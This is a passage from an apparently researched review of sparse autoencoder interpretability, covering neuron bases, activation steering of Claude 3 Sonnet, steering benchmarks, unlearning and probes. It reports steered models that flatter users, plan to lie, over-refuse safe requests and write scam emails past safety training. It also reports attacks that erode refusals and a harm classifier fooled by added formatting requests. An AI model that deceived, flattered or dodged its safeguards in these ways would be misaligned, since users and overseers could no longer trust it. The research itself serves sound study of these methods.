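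*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, the experts, on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so descriptions that were too broad could still score well. In a stricter test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

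*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a problem for the idea that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, because a neuron with two unrelated concepts in its output vector would add both every time it fired.

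One reply from defenders of learned dictionaries is that the sparsity result may not generalise. The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number needed rose about twentyfold. Even in the Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons per layer on each token, while Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 for an SAE. The two methods lose different amounts of accuracy, so the comparison is rough, but a person tracing one prediction could have more neurons to read than latents.

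Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They stress that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable. Someone who wants one unit per concept would still need a way to group the neurons, which a dictionary is meant to provide. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model.

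Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream either. Many SAEs in use, including the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, are trained on activations from that stream, whose coordinates have no special status. Neuron vectors could help there, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But attention heads also add to the stream, and a dictionary made only of MLP neurons has no entries for what the heads add.

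## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet, from Golden Gate Claude to social bias

Steering tests more directly what a latent's direction does inside the language model. Interpretability scores only measure when the latent fires, and agreement between SAEs only measures whether its direction reappears.

A steering experiment can support three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the latent affects the output. This isn't guaranteed, since *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most latents had no causal effect in small models trained on artificial grammars. The second is that the latent's label predicts its effect. The third is that steering with the latent reliably produces the desired change without spoiling the rest of the model's behaviour.

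### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping one latent at a time. They did the following for every token, including those in the user's message:

1. Run Sonnet as far as its middle layer and take the activation $x$.
2. Use the SAE to compute the latents $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and set aside the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Replace the value of the chosen latent, $z_i$, with $k m_i$. Here $m_i$ is the highest value that the latent reached on the SAE's training data, and $k$ is a strength that the researcher chooses.
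4. Rebuild the activation from the edited latents, which gives $\hat{x} + (k m_i - z_i)\,d_i$.
5. Add the reconstruction error back and run the remaining layers on the result.

The reconstruction cancels out, which leaves the clamping formula given earlier, with $c = k m_i$.

Suppose that a latent's highest recorded value is 4 and the strength is 10. The edit sets the latent to 40 on every token, so it adds 40 times the latent's decoder column where the latent is 0 and 37 times the column where the latent is already 3. A negative strength subtracts a multiple of that column, even though the encoder never produces negative values.

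Templeton and colleagues mostly set latents to between −10 and 10 times their maximum activation. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Interesting effects usually required values outside the range seen in training. The team suspects this is because related latents normally activate together, so a single latent has to be exaggerated to have the same effect.

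Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum activation puts Sonnet in a state that ordinary text would probably never produce. Clamping a latent this high shows what its direction can make the model do, but not what the latent contributes at its normal strength. Setting an active latent to zero, as the team did with the latents for Kobe Bryant and California, is more informative about that contribution.

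### Golden Gate Claude

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. For 24 hours that same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Sonnet steered with this latent.

According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 by driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model in which the cook ends up pouring melted chocolate over the bridge.

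This is clear evidence that the latent affects the output and that its label predicts the effect. The label came from text about the bridge, but the steered conversations were about money, love and cooking, where the latent would normally be inactive. The demonstration didn't include a random direction as a control, but it hardly needed one, because steering with a random direction would be very unlikely to make the model talk about this bridge.

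Anthropic presented Golden Gate Claude only as a research demonstration that might behave in jarring ways, and it was not a usable way to control the model. The company also called it a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That describes the edit fairly, since it changes one direction, but the effect on behaviour was very broad, and the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

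### Errors, flattery and scams

The paper's other examples show more varied effects:

| Latent | Strength | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Code errors | 3 | invented an error message for correct code |
| Code errors | −5 | ignored a bug and gave the result of the correct code |
| Addition | 5 | read a multiplication function as addition |
| Unsafe code | 5 | wrote a program with a buffer overflow |
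| Sycophantic praise | 5 | praised a user for inventing an old saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | planned to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | admitted that it couldn't forget a word |
| Scam emails | 10 | wrote an email that it would normally refuse to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | described itself as a person |

The code-error latent is among the best evidence that a latent's label can predict the effect of steering it. Raising and lowering the latent had opposite effects, and both fit the label. In one variation, when the team lowered the latent and added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the faulty function without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt. Steering with the addition latent also produced a specific, checkable mistake. When asked what a function returns when it multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function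 returns a sum.

In the sycophancy example, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Sonnet replied that the saying was old, but with the praise latent clamped, it called the user an unmatched genius. Clamping the latent was therefore enough to replace a correction with flattery. This doesn't show that the latent causes Sonnet's ordinary flattery, because the team didn't test the effect of removing it when Sonnet was already giving a flattering answer.

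In the scam example, a user asked for an email requesting money. Sonnet normally refused, but with the latent clamped it wrote an urgent appeal for $1 million. Steering can therefore override a model's safety training, but the experiment doesn't show how. The edit may have weakened whatever produces refusals, or made scam text so likely that it became more likely than a refusal.

A correct change in behaviour can also be weak evidence for a latent's label. When a user told Sonnet to forget a word, it normally replied that it had, although a transformer can't do this. Clamping a latent for internal conflict just before the reply made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The two labels mean different things, so the effect on this prompt doesn't show which label is right, or whether both are.

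The team chose these single prompts as illustrations, so they show that labels can predict effects, but not how often they do. Templeton and colleagues warned that a latent's effects might differ from what its activations suggest, but said they had not yet seen this happen. Five months later, Anthropic reported several such cases.

### Testing 29 latents

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues tested steering with benchmarks instead of single examples. They chose 29 latents from Sonnet's largest SAE, most of them related to social bias or politics. The full list, in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), includes latents for ageism, racism, abortion, political neutrality and balanced views, and a few for less related subjects such as Asian food. One of the 29, for awareness of gender bias, also appears in the earlier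 paper.

The team varied the steering strength between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They measured Sonnet's general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They measured social bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of bias with questions where a stereotype may suggest the wrong answer. They also asked multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and counted how often Sonnet chose the answer opposing abortion or immigration.

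The team sampled ten answers to each question. If Sonnet picks a given answer half the time, an estimate of that rate from ten samples has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An average over many questions is much more precise, but the team still saw fluctuations, especially at steering strengths near zero.

On MMLU, accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. This held for all 29 latents, which surprised the team. Accuracy on PubMedQA followed a similar pattern for most of them. The team tested only nine strengths on MMLU, so the limits of −5 and 5 are approximate.

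Two of the earlier paper's most striking examples, the bridge and the scam email, used a strength of 10, well outside the sweet spot. Those latents weren't among the 29, so their limits could differ. But a comparison of replies at several strengths suggests that steering too strongly can make the model stray from the request. With the gender-bias latent at 5, Sonnet completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it answered the same request with a paragraph about men in elementary teaching.

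### Effects on opinions and bias

Within the sweet spot, some latents had large effects that matched their labels, while others had effects that their labels didn't suggest:

| Latent | What the team measured | Change | Does the label suggest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | anti-abortion answers | +50% | yes |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | anti-immigration answers | +21.6% | no |
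| Immigrants taking jobs | anti-immigration answers | +3.9% | yes, but the effect is small |
| Left-wing politics | anti-abortion answers | −47% | yes |
| Left-wing politics | anti-immigration answers | about −25% | yes |
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias | +10% | the topic, but not the direction |
| Gender bias awareness | age bias | +13% | no |
| Multiple perspectives | age bias | −17% | partly |
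| Multiple perspectives | disability bias | −7% | partly |

The changes are from a steering strength of −5 to 5, or from 0 to 5 for multiple perspectives. They are probably in percentage points, since Durmus and colleagues describe a fall from 25% to almost zero as a decrease of 25%.

Steering with the pro-life latent had a large effect on answers about abortion, in the expected direction, at strengths that did little harm to MMLU accuracy. But on immigration, it had more than five times the effect of the latent about immigrants. Someone who relied on the labels to choose a latent for changing Sonnet's answers on immigration would have picked the less effective one.

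Strengthening the gender-bias latent failed in a different way. It raised Sonnet's gender bias score, although the latent fires on discussions of bias and might have been expected to make Sonnet more careful. Durmus and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the test then counted as bias. They also point out that a label describes the topic of the text on which a latent fires, which doesn't necessarily indicate whether the latent will increase or decrease something. The nurse example in the earlier paper was a better guide than the label, because the same latent at the same strength had already led Sonnet to say that the example sentence usually takes a feminine pronoun.

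The latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives gave the most encouraging results, tending to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. The neutrality latent slightly lowered accuracy on BBQ. The multiple-perspectives latent lowered the overall bias score by about 3% without lowering accuracy. If the nine categories count equally, the reductions for age and disability alone would lower the average by $(17 + 7)/9 \approx 2.7$ points, so the average effect on the other seven must have been small.

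These two latents are the study's best evidence for a usable control. But the team chose them from 29 based on their results on the same test that measured their benefit. A new test, which the team did not run in the study, would probably show a smaller benefit.

Steering with a latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. The team interprets this as neutrality, but choosing at random between two answers would also give 50%. Sonnet's steady MMLU scores make it unlikely that steering made its answers random in general, but the scores can't rule this out for questions of opinion.

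The study therefore gives good evidence that many of these latents affect the output, but mixed evidence that their labels predict what those effects will be. Durmus and colleagues conclude that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and that anyone deploying a steered model would first need to evaluate it carefully.

### Why a label can miss the effect

A feature's label depends on the encoder, but steering uses only the decoder column. Training optimizes the encoder and decoder together to reconstruct activations, but it doesn't require that adding the column to an unrelated activation produce the concept in the output. Durmus and colleagues note that there is no inherent reason for a feature's label to match its steering effect.

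Feature hedging, in which a latent's direction includes a little of a correlated feature, could explain some of the side effects. Suppose the pro-life latent's decoder column is $p + 0.2c$, where $p$ is the direction for opposition to abortion and $c$ is the direction for conservative politics in general. At the latent's highest recorded value $m$, the column adds $m$ of $p$ and only $0.2m$ of $c$. At a strength of 5, it adds

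$$5m\,(p + 0.2c) = 5m\,p + m\,c.$$

If the two features normally reach similar strengths, steering adds conservative politics at about full strength. An impurity that hardly matters when the latent is used as a detector can therefore have a large effect on steering.

The association could also be in Sonnet itself. Durmus and colleagues found similar side effects when they gave Sonnet written instructions instead of steering it. An instruction to generally support abortion rights led to 16% anti-immigration answers, and one to generally oppose abortion led to 51%. With stronger versions of the two instructions, the gap was much smaller, at 41% and 48%. Still, even a latent that represented only opposition to abortion might affect answers about immigration if Sonnet has learned that the two opinions often go together.

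The team steered the whole prompt, including the question, so a changed answer may result from a change in how Sonnet processed the question. Durmus and colleagues suggest steering only the reply. They also propose scaling up latents that are already active, or changing one latent only when another is active, because adding a fixed amount everywhere may produce activations that are meaningless to the model.

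The team acknowledges other limits. The study covers 29 latents out of millions and only five evaluations, all of them multiple-choice. The team didn't test how the results depend on SAE size, and compared steering with other methods only briefly.

### Later tests on open models

The shared sweet spot doesn't seem to carry over to other models. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) tried to reproduce the bridge demonstration by steering Llama 3.1 8B with a latent for the Eiffel Tower. The best strength was about twice the latent's maximum recorded activation, and above roughly four times the maximum the output was almost always gibberish. The right strength also depended on the prompt. Asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at 1.7 times the maximum and broke down at 2.3 times. When the user asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 1.7 times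 but worked at 2.3 times.

Latents in the same model can also need different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a latent whose decoder column has many close neighbours can change a model's refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. This is compatible with the Sonnet results, which concern how much steering the model tolerates before its MMLU performance drops, rather than how much is needed for a desired effect. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model, also reduced its performance on unrelated benchmarks.

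Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether feature labels hold across a range of steering strengths. One latent in Gemma 2 2B is labeled as representing disclaimers in which the model says it is only an AI. Lowering it reduced the share of replies with such a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of replies in which the model wrote as "we" from 6% to 100%, which would not be expected from the label, while the text remained fluent.

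When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised a similar latent in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 88% to 34%, the opposite of what the latent's label suggests. However, most of these replies had become repetitive. By a strict measure of repetition, only 12 of 96 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, but the standard check for broken text flagged none. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU would be unlikely to reveal this damage, because the model only has to pick an answer. The sweet spot for steering Sonnet may therefore be narrower for writing than for multiple-choice questions.

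Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ran the random-direction control that the Sonnet experiments lacked. They simultaneously suppressed three Qwen latents labeled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. In 7 of 72 replies, the model filled its text with meaningless codes, most often in recipes for tomato soup. Random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount produced this failure in only 6 of 2,400 replies, so the effect depends on the directions and not just the size of the edit. But suppressing any one of the three latents at the same strength left the recipes intact, so testing latents separately can miss harm they cause together.

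One remedy, recommended by *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), is to label latents by what they do as well as by what activates them. Arad and colleagues found that few latents score highly on both counts, which suggests that it matters which latents one chooses. Researchers can guess a latent's effect with little computation by calculating which words its decoder column directly favours. But *From Input to Output* (2026) found that in a model's middle layers, neither this calculation nor the text that activates a latent reliably describes its effect. The SAEs for Sonnet were trained on the middle layer, so researchers may have to steer with each latent to find out what it does.

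Even a latent with a known effect may not control the whole reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off an off-topic answer, said it was wrong, and returned to the question while still being steered. It did this 3.8% of the time, and smaller models did it less often. Setting 26 other latents to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Templeton and colleagues had seen something similar in Sonnet when they clamped a latent for hatred to 20 times its maximum. The model alternated between making racist statements and condemning itself for them, but it didn't recover.

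## Steering and unlearning compared with simpler methods

Golden Gate Claude showed that changing one latent can change what a model writes, but an instruction to mention the bridge in every reply would probably have had a similar effect. Researchers have to compare an SAE with other ways of doing the same job to show that it is useful for steering.

Prompting costs almost nothing and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, costs more but can change the model more thoroughly. A third alternative also adds a direction to the activations, but computes it without an SAE:

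$$v = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent}).$$

Computing this difference of means, $v$, takes only a few dozen examples of each kind. Steering with $v$ is the most informative comparison for an SAE because it differs from steering with a latent mainly in where the direction comes from. If $v$ works as well as the latent, the SAE helps only when labelled examples are unavailable.

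### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made these comparisons on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to work a concept into the model's replies to ordinary requests. A language model then rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

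$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. These are the steering results for the 9B model:

| Method | Layer 20 concepts | Layer 31 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LoRA (trains a small addition to the weights) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction per concept) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
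| Difference of means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE latent | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The SAE did even worse than these averages might suggest. Any reply that avoids a zero on all three criteria gets at least 1, so an average of 0.19 means that at most 19% of the steered replies did so. With prompting, at least 54% did.

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The difference of means was among the best, with an average area under the curve of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SAE latents averaged about 0.70.

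The choice of concepts helped the SAE by guaranteeing that each concept had a latent, which someone starting from their own concept couldn't count on. But the labels came from a language model, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be poor, which could have lowered the SAE's scores. They also used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score above 0.9, but the steering scores stayed at 0.19 and 0.14. Bad labels can therefore explain much of the failure at detection, but not the failure at steering.

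### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Their test begins with the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder column most directly favours. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether boosting the latent makes the model produce tokens from the list. They run the model once on the neutral opening "In my experience,", with the latent strongly boosted, and compute

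$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model. Gemma's vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any likely token, so the score is close to a plain increase in probability.

In Gemma 2, high input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent at layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

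Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, then kept only the latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, rerun with high output scores only | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The filtered latents came close to LoRA's published score at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, though prompting still scored about twice as high. Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores. Measured against their own rerun, the improvement was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the difference may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

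*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a partial rebuttal of AxBench, got better results still from the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the existing labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users had given their posts. They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, dropped those with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to have mattered more.

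Both replies are weakened by discarding latents that steer badly or match no label well, along with their concepts, while the published LoRA score covers all of AxBench's concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that has a good latent. Discarding concepts may also explain why picking latents with labelled examples helped Jørgensen and Hansen but not Wu and colleagues, who had to find a latent for every concept. The tags were probably easier concepts too, since prompting also scored higher on them. So these studies show that some SAE latents steer well, but not that an SAE will usually have one that does for the concept a person needs.

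*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tended to work about equally well. The paper therefore suggests including the several latents that a concept may have split into. But anyone who has trained the probe already has labelled examples and could compute a difference of means from them.

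### The ranking in 2026

Prompting doesn't win every comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark by Gurgurov and others that steered Llama 3.1 8B into replying in each of 32 languages. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the reply was in the right language and how relevant it was:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means on the activations | 84.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
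| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference of means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

The first and last rows use nearly the same method, but the version that goes through the SAE scored half as high. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two versions edited different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to reconstruction error or any other single cause.

Simple methods may also have more room to improve than the 2025 figures suggest. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.91 for LoRA in a November 2026 rerun of AxBench on Gemma 2 2B, well above the 0.6 that Wu and colleagues got on the 9B model. The settings differ, but matching the original LoRA score is now a less impressive result for an SAE.

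Prompting still works better than SAEs for inserting a concept into a reply, and well-chosen latents roughly match the weaker fine-tuning results. A difference of means works best for changing the language of a reply, followed by prompting, and SAEs do much worse than both. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. That matters for judging the quality of the latents, but not for simply changing the model's behavior. They also describe steering as a controlled form of damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products than for research.

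### Removing hazardous knowledge

SAEs might be better suited to suppressing a concept than to adding one, since a latent indicates when the unwanted concept is present. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested each model on a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those it answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, so the correct answers were very unlikely to be guesses. This left 172 questions for the first model.

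Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, perhaps because other latents and the reconstruction error still carried the information. To get an effect, the team had to set the latent to a negative value wherever it fired. For example, a latent for natural selection and adaptation fired on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When it was set to about −20, the model switched from the right answer to one wrong answer, with a probability above 0.99. Its performance on unrelated questions did not fall until the value went below −30. However, the model still answered correctly under 5 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices. Its confidence in one wrong answer also suggests that the edit misdirected the model rather than removing the knowledge.

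To cover more topics, the team selected latents that fired often on hazardous biology texts but on less than about 1% of Wikipedia tokens. They suppressed 10, 20 or 50 of these at once and compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them elsewhere. For a similar amount of unlearning, suppressing latents harmed answers on subjects such as geography and computer science more than RMU did, but increased the loss on ordinary web text less.

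To test whether the biology latents' directions mattered, the team ran a control in which they suppressed a random latent instead whenever a biology latent fired. This worked much less well in one Gemma model, as expected if those directions represent biology. It worked just as well in the other, so there the SAE may have served only as a detector that triggered a disruptive edit. The edit didn't change the weights in either model, and the knowledge remains in them. RMU has a similar limitation. Farrell and colleagues cite a finding that removing a single direction from the activations brings back much of what RMU suppressed.

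### Making a model refuse more often

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They looked at which latents fired while it refused one such request, tested them by clamping, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. This table compares two clamping values with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before it answered:

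| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| System prompt | 70% | 18% | 68% | 84% |
| Latent at 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| Latent at 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

Clamping made Phi-3 much more likely to refuse, but no better at distinguishing which requests to refuse. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 percentage points without intervention, 50 with the latent clamped at 10, and 28 with it clamped at 12. The system prompt didn't widen the gap either, but it left the model's other abilities almost intact. In longer conversations designed to gradually overcome the model's refusals, the system prompt reduced the rate of successful attacks from 56% to 29%, while clamping the latent at 12 reduced it to 33%.

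The steered model scored lower on MMLU and maths because it gave more wrong answers, and O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among them. On MMLU it chose option C far more than any other. Clamping an unrelated philosophy latent did comparable or greater damage, so the damage comes from this kind of steering and not from refusal itself. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. The team suggests steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a request, which would spare ordinary users most of the damage.

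### Where SAEs did better

In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) released SAEs to stop Llama 3.1 8B from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in its code. Training them on a billion tokens of Python and coding instructions took about nine hours on one A100 GPU. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), switching off the relevant latents worked better than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce.

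Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removed an unwanted cue from a classifier. It had the same bias as the classifier in the SCR metric, since they trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Their method, SHIFT, estimates which latents most affect the classifier's answers and has a person read the text on which each one fires. In this case there were 67 latents. The person judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and the team set those to zero. The team then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

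| | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 62% | 87% | 24% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 76% | 73% | 42% |
| Concept bottleneck, an earlier method | 83% | 60% | 68% |
| SHIFT | 89% | 54% | 76% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93% | 52% | 89% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93% | 49% | 92% |

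An unbiased classifier's predictions would agree with gender 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Using gender labels to choose the 55 latents gave the same accuracy on profession as relying on the person's judgement. The experiment used the tiny Pythia-70M, but *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models. Its method's accuracy was comparable to or slightly better than SHIFT's, with fewer latents and much less computation.

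For image generators, *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used SAE latents to block chosen concepts and got the best results to date on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for this task. It made image generation about 10% slower and worked less well on concepts absent from the SAE's training data. Another weakness is that one concept may be spread over several latents. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses labels during training to concentrate it.

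All three tasks had narrow targets that were easy to recognise. This matters more than the fact that they all involved removing something, since the biology experiment did too, and there the SAE did worse than fine-tuning. Regular expressions look unlike most other text, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its content with harmless biology. The first and third tasks also used SAEs trained on the relevant kind of data. The grammar task on GPT-2 Small, where SAEs nearly matched a handmade dictionary, had both advantages. Smith and colleagues called most of the successes niche or contrived, though they counted the image results among the "signs of life".

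The simpler methods also lacked the labelled data they need in the regular-expression and biography tasks. How much this matters depends on how hard the data are to get. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the examples for all their concepts. Someone could probably do the same for regular expressions, or check the finished code for them and regenerate it if any appear. The lack of labelled data is harder to overcome in the biography task. A researcher who suspects that the classifier relies on gender could compute a gender direction from other text, but one who has no idea what cue it has picked up doesn't know which examples to collect. Reading a list of 67 latents could reveal the cue.

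## Linear probes and Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise the method

Labelled examples are easy to collect for many of the properties that AI companies want to detect, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. A linear probe can learn from these examples, but it may also learn accidental patterns in the dataset and then fail on new examples. Researchers hoped that probes trained on SAE latents would be less likely to fail in this way. Several groups tested this between October 2024 and March 2025, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised SAEs partly because of the results.

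### Why a few latents might generalise better

In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, and it can use any direction that helps separate the training examples. An SAE probe runs the activation through the encoder and uses only $k$ of the latents:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i z_i, \qquad |I| = k.$$

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they add no new information. But researchers hoped that limiting the probe to a few meaningful latents would stop it from learning the wrong thing.

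Suppose that 90% of the harmless training examples contain a question mark and none of the harmful ones do. An ordinary linear probe with a penalty on large weights lowers its loss by using both harmful intent and the missing question mark, so it will score harmful questions too low. A probe limited to one latent uses the one for harmful intent, because it separates the examples better, and the question mark has no influence.

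This argument depends on the SAE having a clean latent for harmful intent, or a few latents that together define it. The true concept also has to fit the training examples better than the accidental cue does. If every harmless example were a question, a question-mark latent would fit just as well, and sparsity would not favour the harmful-intent latent over it.

### Biological weapons and deception

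The first results were mildly encouraging. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) described preliminary work at Anthropic on classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either latents or raw activations as inputs. Evidence of harm can appear anywhere in a prompt, so they took each latent's highest value across all tokens, a step called max-pooling. On most synthetic test sets, the latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet.

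The largest gap appeared on a test set of synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. The classifier on latents had an AUC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The hypothesis predicts this kind of advantage for latents.

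It is less clear that the latents had isolated the concept. In one run on Sonnet, a classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage leaves a little of each latent's direction in the error, but they didn't test this.

Using latents also did not stop the classifier from relying on an accidental cue. One influential latent fired on requests for academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. When the team added such requests to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake. The latents were still useful because someone could read them and find the cue. Phrases the team found by looking at raw activations fooled both classifiers much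 less often.

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried both linear probes and sparse autoencoder probes for detecting deceptive behaviour and found that the linear probes did better.

### A test on 113 datasets

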